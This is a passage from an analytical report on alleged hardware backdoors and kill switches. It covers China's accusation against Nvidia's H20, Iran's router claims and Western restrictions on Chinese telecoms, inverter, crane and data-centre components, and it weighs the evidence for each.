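Nvidia denied the accusation the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). On 5 August, it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese.

In its reply, Nvidia argues that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers or a hostile state could take over and the chip's owner could not remove. It points out that its GPUs are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so the damage could spread well beyond AI. It also notes that governments and companies worked to eliminate Spectre and Meltdown, two serious CPU flaws, after researchers discovered them.

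Nvidia cites the example of the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its backdoor undermined users' trust. Yuyuan Tantian argued instead that the chip's failure taught the United States to arrange backdoors quietly. The Crypto AG case gives that suspicion some support but does not connect Nvidia to any similar arrangement.

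Even if kill switches are a terrible idea, that doesn't prove the H20 lacks one, since governments sometimes accept such risks. Nvidia was also addressing Washington, not just China. Its reply begins with the "pundits and policymakers" who want kill switches in GPUs, and in August 2025 the best-known proposals came from Washington.

Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, but it defends software that monitors and updates them with the customer's "knowledge and consent". Even if the denial is true, Nvidia could later use its signing key to add a control to firmware. Nvidia could also be sincere but wrong if someone tampered with the chips without its knowledge.

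In November 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to run Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. Operators who must accept monitoring to do business have less choice than those who opt in, so their consent is less clear. The requirement does not make the 2025 denial false, because the software is not part of the chip.

### Testing the accusation in parts

| Claim | Public evidence in August 2025 | What came out later | Assessment |
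|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can track an Nvidia GPU | Published designs for delay checks; Foster's statements | Nvidia built software to estimate a GPU's location | True if the customer runs the software on a connected server |
| Someone can shut down an Nvidia GPU remotely | Proposals for expiring licences, including one that a firmware update might add to the H100 | Licence locks for GPUs were still a proposal in December 2026 | Plausible, but no public demonstration |
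| The H20 contains either function | Unnamed experts; no published test | No published test or finding | Unproved |
| The United States could use the function against a Chinese cluster | General descriptions of timers, licence checks and updates | Nvidia's instructions for newer racks leave firmware installation to the operator | Depends on the function and on the operator's precautions |

The accusation depends on the third claim, which has the least evidence. Later events strengthened the first claim, but mostly for other chips. The heise online article *"Sophisticated" backdoors* describes the H20 as a slimmed-down H100, and Fleet Intelligence does not offer its daily attestation check for that generation. American officials also had less reason to track the H20 than other models, because location verification is meant to reveal chips smuggled into China, and Nvidia sold the H20 there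 legally. A saboteur might still want to know which data centre had the chips.

The trackers hidden in server shipments do not support the claim about the H20 either, because they were separate devices, not functions of a chip.

Remote shutdown would be difficult to keep both hidden and controllable. A careful operator can block a remote command, and the attacker would have to set a timer's date before delivery. A chip that stops working unless it regularly receives permission would be easy to notice, as a reader commented under Schneier's post.

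Chinese advice on updates was inconsistent. The Ministry of State Security recommended updating operating systems regularly as a defence against backdoors, while Yuyuan Tantian warned that updates to Nvidia's software could activate one.

### The routers in Isfahan

On 14 April 2026, the Iranian news agency Fars reported that a "significant" amount of American-made communications equipment had stopped working during an American attack on Isfahan Province. According to Arab Times (2026), Fars cited "field observations" and named products from Cisco, Juniper Networks and Fortinet.

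Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes* also lists MikroTik among the accused vendors, though it is a Latvian company. Devices reportedly restarted or disconnected even though Iran had cut itself off from the global internet. Iranian media called this a sign of "deep sabotage" and suggested that code hidden in the firmware had activated at a preset time or on a satellite signal. TechSpot's *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers* reports another theory, that the cause was a botnet, a group of devices that hackers already control.

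On 2 March, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that American cyber and space operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks before the first strikes. He did not say how, and the United States has not responded to the claim about Isfahan.

Fars did not say which attack it meant, but its photograph showed an American aircraft destroyed during an operation in early April. If the equipment failed during that operation, Caine's statement cannot have referred to the failure, because he spoke a month earlier.

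Iran had released no proof of its claim by April, according to Barrientos in *Iran Claims US Hijacked Enterprise Routers During Airstrikes*. To test the claim forensically, investigators would need the number and models of the failed devices, their firmware versions, logs and copies of their memory, and the number of similar devices that kept working. Outsiders could not easily check the claim because Iran's internet traffic had been at about 1% of its normal level since 28 February.

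Iran's isolation from the internet is weaker evidence of a vendor backdoor than it sounds, because cutting the international links can leave domestic networks running, and hackers who broke in earlier could leave a program behind. An Iranian official named Sarafraz said some of the worst cyberattacks on the country had happened during internet shutdowns, according to *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access*. The Saudi newspaper Okaz lists malicious data sent from inside the network as one possible explanation.

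| Explanation | How it could work without the global internet | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendors installed backdoors | A timer, or a signal from inside Iran | The same hidden code in official firmware on devices elsewhere |
| A spy agency altered the devices during shipment | A timer, or a signal from inside Iran | Changes found only in equipment bound for Iran |
| Hackers exploited ordinary flaws | They entered before the shutdown or from a domestic network | Traces of the intrusion in logs or memory |
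| The attack damaged power or cables | No hacking needed | Power records, and failures in other brands at the same sites |

Vendor backdoors require the most assumptions of these explanations. The United States would have needed separate arrangements with three American companies and a Latvian one, and all of the backdoors would have had to work at the same time. By contrast, a brief loss of power could restart equipment from every brand at once. If Chinese devices in the same buildings also failed, that would suggest American vendors were not responsible, but the published accounts do not include that information.

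Hackers have disabled many Iranian network devices before by exploiting an ordinary flaw. A 2018 attack affected 200,000 switches worldwide, including 3,500 in Iran, and left an American flag on some screens, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Hit by Global Cyber Attack That Left US Flag on Screens* (2018). Iran's communications ministry blamed a vulnerability.

The vendors' records give Iran some reason for suspicion. Besides the NSA's interception of Cisco equipment, Tom's Hardware describes Juniper's 2015 disclosure of unauthorised code in its firewall software that could have let attackers bypass logins and decrypt traffic. In 2016, Fortinet acknowledged that older versions of its software contained fixed passwords for remote access. In 2019, the security company Tenable showed that an attacker could use a series of flaws in MikroTik routers to install a lasting backdoor. These cases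 make hidden access plausible, but they do not show that anyone used it in Isfahan or that a vendor helped.

If the failures were an attack at all, it is more likely that hackers exploited ordinary flaws, which would not have required the vendors' cooperation. The United States has admitted disrupting Iranian communications.

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center promoted the Iranian story as further evidence of American backdoors. The centre has repeatedly claimed that the United States invented Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against Western infrastructure that American and allied intelligence agencies attribute to China. Chinese reports then spread the Iranian accusation to other outlets, including the Saudi newspaper Okaz. This coverage adds little evidence because it repeats claims from Iranian media.

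### What each side had to gain

The H20 summons came two weeks after the United States allowed sales of the chip to resume and days after trade talks in Stockholm (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). Analysts disagreed about the purpose of the summons. According to Notebookcheck, Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics thought China saw Nvidia's chips as leverage in negotiations because it had better domestic alternatives. Charlie Chai of 86Research expected mostly symbolic pressure because most Chinese developers still depended on CUDA.

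China also wanted to promote its own chipmakers. American officials had said that allowing H20 sales could limit Huawei's growth in China, and Geopolitechs reports that this made Chinese observers more suspicious of the chip. Yuyuan Tantian's article complains that the H20 has only about 20% of the H100's computing power and falls short of a Chinese energy-efficiency standard, and ends by reminding consumers that they can choose not to buy the chip. Regulators probably wouldn't need the energy-efficiency argument if they had proof of a kill switch.

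But the fear may also be sincere. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips, and Foster had publicly proposed blocking unlicensed ones. A Chinese official could reasonably worry about these proposals and still use them as leverage in trade talks.

Nvidia had reasons to deny the accusation. China had provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue the previous year, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. Notebookcheck cites a report that Nvidia had just ordered roughly 300,000 H20s from TSMC. Admitting to a backdoor would also have frightened customers in other countries.

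Iran's government had reason to blame hidden American backdoors rather than its own poorly protected networks. It was also interested in Chinese technology for restricting internet access, and distrust of American equipment would make a switch to Chinese suppliers easier to justify.

The United States benefits from uncertainty. Caine described the effect of the cyber operations without revealing the method, much like the partial disclosure that Green and Long discuss. If American officials denied every false accusation, their silence about a true one would suggest it was true, so a general refusal to comment makes sense whether or not Iran is right.

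### How far an accusation or a denial should change anyone's mind

A statement is useful evidence only if its author would be much more likely to make it when it is true. Suppose that an observer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the H20 contains an implant, so the odds are 0.05 to 0.95, or about 0.053. The observer then updates the odds with each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence with an implant ÷ chance of the evidence without one)

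China had political and commercial reasons to accuse Nvidia whether or not its chips contained an implant. If the chance of an accusation was 60% with an implant and 40% without one, the accusation multiplies the odds of an implant by 1.5, raising the probability from 5% to about 7%. Nvidia would almost certainly deny having a backdoor whether or not one existed, so its denial barely changes the odds.

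The CAC's later silence is slight evidence against an implant. If China had a 20% chance of finding and publicising a real one by December 2026, silence was 80% likely with an implant and nearly 100% likely without one. This brings the probability of an implant back down to about 6%. The effect is small because implants are hard to find, and a government that found one might keep it secret to study it or to avoid revealing how its inspectors work.

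Forensic evidence would matter far more than a press statement. If independent laboratories had a 50% chance of confirming a real implant and a 0.1% chance of falsely reporting one, a positive report would multiply the original odds by 500 and raise the probability of an implant from 5% to about 96%. All these inputs are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence would remain large under most reasonable choices.

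Bloomberg's claim about Supermicro motherboards lacks such evidence too. Iran might find it easier than China to provide this evidence, because damage to a router's stored data can be simpler to examine than a circuit inside an accelerator. Iran could give independent investigators a failed router and a working one of the same model, and they could compare the two as Reversemode compared Viasat's modems.

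## Western measures against Chinese-made equipment

Western governments have taken stronger measures against Chinese equipment than China has taken against Nvidia. They have told operators to remove Chinese mobile network gear, barred new models of foreign-made inverters and set security rules for Chinese port cranes. Inspectors reportedly found undocumented radios and modems in some of these products, but no government has published proof that a Chinese manufacturer built a means of sabotage into them. The bans are weak evidence of implants, and some recent American ones also cover goods from friendly countries.

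### Huawei and ZTE

The public American case against Huawei and its smaller rival ZTE began with a 2012 report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee said the companies had not properly explained their ties to the Chinese state, and advised American network operators to avoid both companies. It put further material in a classified annex, which outsiders cannot assess.

In December 2021, Bloomberg reported that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a 2012 update to Huawei equipment at an Australian telecoms company. The code reportedly recorded communications, sent them to China and deleted itself after a few days. Investigators believed that Chinese spies had worked among the technicians who maintained the equipment. If true, this would be an abuse of a vendor channel, but for spying rather than sabotage. Nearly two dozen former officials said they had been briefed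 on the case. Huawei denied the accusation, and nobody has published the code.

British inspectors, who could read Huawei's source code, found poor engineering and did not blame the Chinese state for it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Huawei and ZTE have been on it since March 2021 (FCC, 2026). New telecoms equipment from either company cannot get the approval it needs for sale in the United States. In July 2026, the FCC extended this rule to components. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) bars approval of a device containing digital parts from a listed company if the device would be barred had that company made it.

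Removing equipment already in use has been slower. The FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion for small operators to replace their Huawei and ZTE gear, but Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion and did not fill the gap until December 2024. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, estimates that replacement in Europe could cost up to €40 billion, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026). The operator Drei expects to pay several hundred million euros in Austria alone, where it has several thousand mobile sites. Operators have an incentive to estimate high because they want long deadlines or public money. In October, *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, publicised a similar warning from the heads of 17 European operators.

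| Place | Main rule in December 2026 | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No approval for new Huawei or ZTE telecoms equipment; subsidies for small operators that replace it | Depends on the operator |
| Britain | Operators must remove Huawei from 5G networks | End of 2027 |
| Germany | Operators have agreed to remove critical Huawei and ZTE parts from the 5G core, then from the systems that manage the rest of the network | End of 2026 for the core, end of 2029 for the rest |
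| European Union | Draft law on high-risk suppliers | 36 months after the EU publishes a list of suppliers, in the original draft |

The European Commission proposed its draft law in January 2026. National governments want a more flexible deadline that reflects the security risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) cites a Politico report that they have also dropped a plan to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks because they feared Chinese trade retaliation. Huawei could still face restrictions as an individual supplier. China's commerce ministry had already told EU countries to correct their "erroneous practices", according to Xinhua's *China voices serious concern over certain EU countries' ban on Chinese equipment* (2026). If trade concerns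 can stop governments from naming China, their decision not to name it is weak evidence about the safety of Chinese equipment, just as a ban would be.

### Inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Manufacturers build in remote access for updates and maintenance, which utilities usually put behind a firewall. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and others, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A hidden radio could let someone bypass the firewall and switch the inverter off.

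The Reuters report relied on two anonymous people, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined, so it is unclear how common the radios were. The Department of Energy said that manufacturers often fail to document functions and that an undocumented function "may not have malicious intent". For example, a manufacturer might use the same communications board in many products and omit it from some of their manuals. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

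In August 2025, the Federal Highway Administration cited federal and state reports when it warned of undocumented cellular radios in inverters and batteries used for roadside equipment, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The warning makes it more likely that the radios exist, but the agency may have been repeating discoveries that had already been reported. pv magazine also complained that the warning did not make clear which equipment was suspect.

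Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council says in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) that Chinese manufacturers have supplied the inverters for more than 220 gigawatts of European solar capacity, and that control of about 10 gigawatts could seriously disrupt the grid. On these figures, an attacker would need to control less than 5% of the Chinese-supplied capacity. Experts quoted by Reuters put the threshold at 3 to 4 gigawatts. Podewils represents European competitors of the Chinese companies, but he also says that all inverter makers have "something like a kill switch", normally for safety or to stabilise the grid. DW knew of no case of Chinese inverters being used to shut down part of a European grid.

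In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament barred Chinese manufacturers, and those from other countries it considers a threat, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. The law applied to new installations from May 2025 and gave the owners of existing ones another year to comply. Owners can keep Chinese inverters if they cut off the manufacturer's remote control. The law prevents a manufacturer from misusing the documented connection, but it would not stop sabotage through a hidden radio or a timer in the firmware.

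The United States banned new models of foreign-made inverters on 28 July 2026, when the FCC added them to the Covered List on the advice of security agencies. The reasons the FCC quotes concern what foreign firms "could" do, such as turning inverters off or using them to collect data, and do not mention any device that inspectors had found. The ban also applies to German and Japanese inverters.

To apply for an exemption from the ban, a foreign manufacturer must disclose its owners and suppliers and present a plan to expand manufacturing in the United States, according to the law firm Stoel Rives' *It Happened*. The application guidance calls for details of planned spending, hiring and factory space, but not for a code audit or any other test of whether someone could manipulate the device remotely. That makes the ban look at least partly like industrial policy.

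Owners can keep inverters already in use. On the day of the ban, the FCC waived a rule that would have blocked software and firmware updates to models it had approved earlier, and the waiver lasts until at least January 2029. Without it, owners could not have fixed known flaws, but it also leaves the suspected manufacturers with the vendor channel that worries the security agencies. If those agencies knew of remote-disable devices in particular installed models, they would probably order the models' removal. The lack of such an order is slight evidence that they know of none, although the expense of removal may also explain it.

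In August, the FCC (2026) narrowed the ban to inverters that can feed power into the public grid and have, or can accept, a component for remote communication or monitoring. It relayed the Department of War's view that other inverters threaten only "local" damage. Many uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that keep a data centre running during a power cut, probably fall outside the ban because they never send power to the grid. But local damage could be enough to stop a training run on an AI cluster.

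In May 2026, the European Commission confirmed that projects could no longer buy Chinese inverters with EU funds it manages directly, but national governments may still buy them with their own money. The Commission later kept its 1 November phase-out deadline despite warnings from investors and the renewable energy industry, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). Further draft rules would target individual high-risk suppliers instead of countries, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026).

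### Port cranes

The Shanghai company ZPMC made about 80% of the cranes that unload container ships in American ports. In 2024, two House committees said their investigation had found ZPMC cranes with cellular modems that the ports had not ordered. One port had more than a dozen modems on crane components and one more in a server room. The committees also said that ZPMC had repeatedly asked for remote access to its American cranes, and that its engineers in China installed control equipment from Western suppliers such as the Swiss company ABB before delivery.

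This evidence is stronger than the inverter report's because named committees made the accusation and described where the modems were, but it does not show sabotage. Crane makers use modems to monitor wear and diagnose faults, and the committees published neither traffic from the modems nor an example of someone using them to interfere with a crane. ZPMC said its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk to any port, and the American port authorities' association said it knew of no security breach caused by a crane.

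The US Coast Guard ordered ports with Chinese cranes to take security measures, but not to stop using the cranes. An unapproved modem on a crane is a security problem whatever its purpose, because an outsider could use it to bypass the port's firewall. A technician who knows it is there can unplug it, which is much easier than removing an implant from firmware.

### Norway's test of a Chinese bus

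Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding area, published a clearer account of a manufacturer's access. In 2025, it tested a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that Yutong could connect directly to each of its buses to update software and diagnose faults. The connection used a Romanian SIM card and gave Yutong access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory the company could stop a bus or make it unusable.

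The VDL bus accepted software changes only through a physical connection, according to ScandAsia, so the comparison is between a bus with remote updates and one without. A European bus with remote updates might have given its maker similar access. Ruter found that the Yutong bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. It also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong used, and the platform's operator then fixed them. Yutong said it encrypted the data, which was stored in Germany, and used it only for maintenance and improvements, according to Fortune (2025).

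Ruter found an ordinary vendor channel that reached a critical system in the Yutong bus. It did not find an implant or describe any attempt to stop a bus. It began building firewalls and a way to delay signals to the bus, so that its staff could examine updates before they reached it. The remedy was fairly simple because the bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world. An AI cluster has many more, through components such as BMCs, switches and power supplies.

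### Chinese parts in AI data centres

AI data centres use few of the products in these disputes, but they rely on other Chinese parts, most importantly optical modules, also called optical transceivers. Chinese companies make two thirds of the world's supply, according to *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026). *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts China's share at 56%. The lower figure may count factories in China, while the higher one counts Chinese companies, some of which also manufacture in countries such as Thailand.

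In August 2026, the FCC was considering a ban on new models of Chinese-made optical modules for data centres, according to *US weighs Chinese optical transceiver ban* (Li, 2026). By mid-September, the FCC had left the modules out of its restrictions, according to *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026). The July rule on components can cover optical modules and circuit boards, but only those from companies on the FCC's Covered List, according to BTW Media. The August version of the list does not name Innolight or Eoptolink, the two leading Chinese makers. Restrictions on components by country of manufacture were still a proposal.

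An optical module could interrupt a training run, because each one contains a small controller with firmware, and a module that fails cuts a link between machines. A module that garbled data would probably slow the run rather than corrupt the model, because the receiving device checks each packet and normally discards damaged ones.

Suppose a cluster has 300,000 modules, half of them from one maker, and a hidden timer disables all 150,000 of that maker's modules on the same day. If the operator keeps spares for 2% of its modules, it has 6,000, enough to replace 4% of the failed ones. With 100 technicians each replacing 20 modules an hour, replacing all 150,000 would take 75 hours. Finding another 144,000 modules that the operator trusts could take months, since most of the world's supply comes from Chinese companies. The operator could restart a smaller run from a checkpoint on the machines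 that still had working links.

| Part | Chinese position | What tampering could do to a training run | What a cut in supply could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical modules | Two thirds of world supply | Stop or slow it | Delay new clusters, and repairs once spares run out |
| Cooling controls | No clear figure | Stop it within minutes | Delay repairs and new clusters |
| Backup batteries | Over 40% of American battery imports; 88% of the EU's lithium-ion imports | Stop it if grid power also fails | Mainly raise costs |
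| Transformers | More than 8,000 high-power units exported to the United States in 2025 | Stop it if one fails and no spare can take the load | Delay new data centres, perhaps by years |
| Grid inverters | 61% of European imports in 2024 | Stop it only if the grid and the site's backup power both fail | Raise the cost of solar power and grid batteries |

Sabotaging a cooling controller could stop a training run faster than sabotaging most power equipment. If coolant stops flowing through a liquid-cooled rack, the GPUs heat up, slow down and then shut down to avoid damage. Western companies such as Vertiv and Schneider Electric make much of the cooling equipment in American data centres, so China probably has less access to it than to optical modules. Operators can also keep cooling controls off the internet and install manual overrides.

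Batteries give a saboteur less control over timing, because a data centre normally runs on grid power. A malicious battery controller could disconnect the batteries and leave the cluster without backup power, but the cluster would keep running until the grid failed. The exception is a cluster that uses batteries to smooth the sudden changes in power use that thousands of GPUs cause together. In February 2025, two senators proposed banning the Department of Homeland Security from buying batteries from six Chinese companies. According to Reuters, Congress had not passed the ban by May 2025. It would not have applied to private data centres.

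Transformers have few electronic controls, but they have attracted suspicion for years. In 2019, American officials sent a large transformer made by the Chinese company JiangSu Huapeng to the Sandia laboratory instead of letting a government-owned utility install it in Colorado. In May 2020, President Trump issued an order restricting purchases of grid equipment from foreign adversaries. The government did not publish what Sandia had found, and the next administration dropped the restrictions, so the order is not evidence that the transformer contained an implant. A shortage of transformers would hurt data centres more predictably than an implant would, because buyers often wait two years or more for a large one.

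### The standard of proof for each side

Western accusations about inverters and cranes are more concrete than China's accusation about the H20, because people in the United States say they found physical devices. But nobody has published photographs of the radios reported in the inverters or a record of what they transmitted, so the inverter report has the same weakness as Iran's claim about American routers. Official secrecy could explain the missing evidence, as it could for the H20, but outsiders cannot check that explanation for either country.

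Ruter considered Yutong's ability to send updates to its buses enough to justify precautions, even without proof of bad intent. By that standard, a Chinese operator is right to worry about Nvidia's signing key and take similar precautions, although Nvidia's documented access is narrower because the operator installs the firmware.

Western governments also argue that Chinese companies cannot refuse their government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and no public court case shows a company successfully resisting such an order. American law is less certain. In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the lock on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple publicly fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on whether the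 government could force a company to sign such software.

This difference gives Western buyers a reason to start with more suspicion of a Chinese supplier than of an American one in the same position, but it is not evidence of an implant in any particular inverter or optical module. It also reassures Chinese buyers less than Washington may expect, because a company can cooperate willingly with an intelligence service or be secretly owned by one, as Crypto AG was by the CIA.

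## China's move to domestic AI hardware

China can also reduce its exposure to American suppliers by buying less from them. Since August 2025, its authorities have discouraged the use of Nvidia chips, excluded them from some data centres and later allowed limited imports. Switching to Huawei's accelerators removes Nvidia's firmware from a cluster. But Huawei still relies on foreign chipmaking machines and some foreign memory, and its chips provide far less computing power than Nvidia's.

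### From the H20 notices to the halt in shipments

In the summer of 2025, around the time the CAC summoned Nvidia, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), which carried Bloomberg's report. The notices did not ban the chip. Asia Business Daily's *China Issues Guidance to Companies Restricting Use of Nvidia H20* cites one source who said the guidance also affected AMD. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China.

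By November, China had issued stricter guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two people cited in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, according to investingLive's *China stipulates that state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips* (2025), so the rule could reach most new projects. China does not appear to have published the guidance, and the details come from anonymous sources.

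Meanwhile, the United States was relaxing its own limits on chip exports. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, American officials began to consider export applications individually, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By May they had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

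China then held back most of the chips. Its planning agency had to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although their American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each. Regulators wanted buyers to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. About 600,000 H200s were there by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carried another Reuters report.

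Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, well within the reported Chinese limit. In November, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the company had stopped shipping these products and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why, so the halt could reflect Chinese restrictions, American politics or both.

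### Which routes the switch closes

An operator that replaces Nvidia accelerators with Huawei's no longer depends on Nvidia's private key, drivers or licences, and avoids any circuit Nvidia might have hidden in the chip. This closes the routes through which the United States could most plausibly corrupt a training run, but only on the new machines. The reported removal order covered data centres at an early stage of construction, so many older Nvidia clusters probably remain in use.

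Memory is the main foreign component in Huawei's accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American export controls took effect in December 2024. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about 510,000 of them with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. A saboteur would have had to alter these stacks at the factory or on the way to Huawei. Smuggled stacks would be easier to intercept because they pass through unofficial dealers, but no public report describes stacks being altered. Withholding memory has been a more effective form of pressure, since the foreign stockpile should run out in 2026 and Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on Huawei's production.

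China's AI processors increasingly come from SMIC, which uses foreign machines whose makers could stop servicing them. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Chip design software is harder to assess. A malicious design program could add a circuit without the engineers knowing, as Ahmed and colleagues showed with FINN. If Huawei uses foreign programs to design its accelerators, its engineers would have to check the finished circuits for additions. The United States has also restricted China's access to this software, requiring export licences for sales from May to July 2025.

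Changing the accelerator does not necessarily change the BMC. A Chinese server can still have a Taiwanese BMC chip and American firmware, so its operator has to check each model for foreign parts. Switching to Huawei may also increase the number of foreign parts in the network. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system uses optical links to join 384 accelerators across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's 72-GPU rack uses copper inside. Chinese optical modules often contain American or Japanese signal-processing chips.

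| Route | Position after a switch to Huawei accelerators | Most plausible effect of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware and updates | Closed to Nvidia; open to anyone who breaks into Huawei | All three |
| Accelerator design | Closed to Nvidia; possible through foreign design software | All three |
| Memory | Open for about a third of 2026 production | Stopping or corrupting a run |
| Chipmaking machines | Open | Delaying future clusters |
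| BMCs | Depends on the server model | Stopping a run |
| Optical modules | Open if they contain foreign chips | Stopping or slowing a run |
| Rented foreign clusters | Unchanged | All three, and loss of access |

Chinese companies that train models in foreign data centres remain exposed to sabotage there, whatever chips they use at home. Faisal reports that the proposed AI Overwatch Act also targets this remote access.

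The licensed H200s leave the sabotage routes through Nvidia open and may add another. The export arrangement imposed a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. American agencies could alter these chips there, without having to divert a shipment abroad. There is no evidence that any agency has done so.

### Smuggled chips and state networks

Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security company Lava said in October 2026 it had found 32 Nvidia B300 chips through monitoring systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom. American rules bar Nvidia from selling the B300 to China. The discovery seems to suggest that a Chinese state company was also ignoring its own government's preference for domestic hardware.

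The Nvidia B300 chips found in China Telecom's network may belong to a customer, since the company provides network services to other organisations. Lava could not determine where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. They would fill only four eight-GPU servers. Nvidia described chip smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", though it has an interest in playing down the problem.

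Other discoveries suggest that smuggling involves more than a few servers. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre and traced one GB300 rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Researchers have also found signs that developers used Blackwell chips for Chinese AI models, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026). Those chips could have been in rented data centres abroad, so this is weaker evidence of smuggling than a rack inside China.

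Chinese institutions also still buy foreign chips openly. A university's procurement result from October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $60,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Such a small purchase may not break the rule on state-funded data centres. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly placed far larger orders, for over three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at a total list price of more than $35 billion. These cards are weaker, and American rules allow their sale. The orders may not be filled, and China could still block the cards. But the companies would hardly have placed such orders if they believed Nvidia was about to sabotage them.

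If Lava, an outside company, could identify GPUs through a monitoring system, a foreign intelligence service probably could too. Reading a monitoring system does not give an intruder control of the chips, but it could help a saboteur choose targets. Smuggled chips are the riskiest for the buyer because they still accept firmware signed by Nvidia and have passed through dealers who could have altered them.

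### The price in computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in H100-equivalents (the arithmetic performance of one Nvidia H100). Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's are about seven times as powerful on average.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment on its buildings to estimate how much power the computers inside could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips the buildings held. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

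| Hardware | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2026 output | 23,000,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |
| Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |
| DeepSeek's planned Ascend cluster | 80,000 |

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. By leaving the chips in Hong Kong, China therefore gave up computing power equal to about two thirds of what Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

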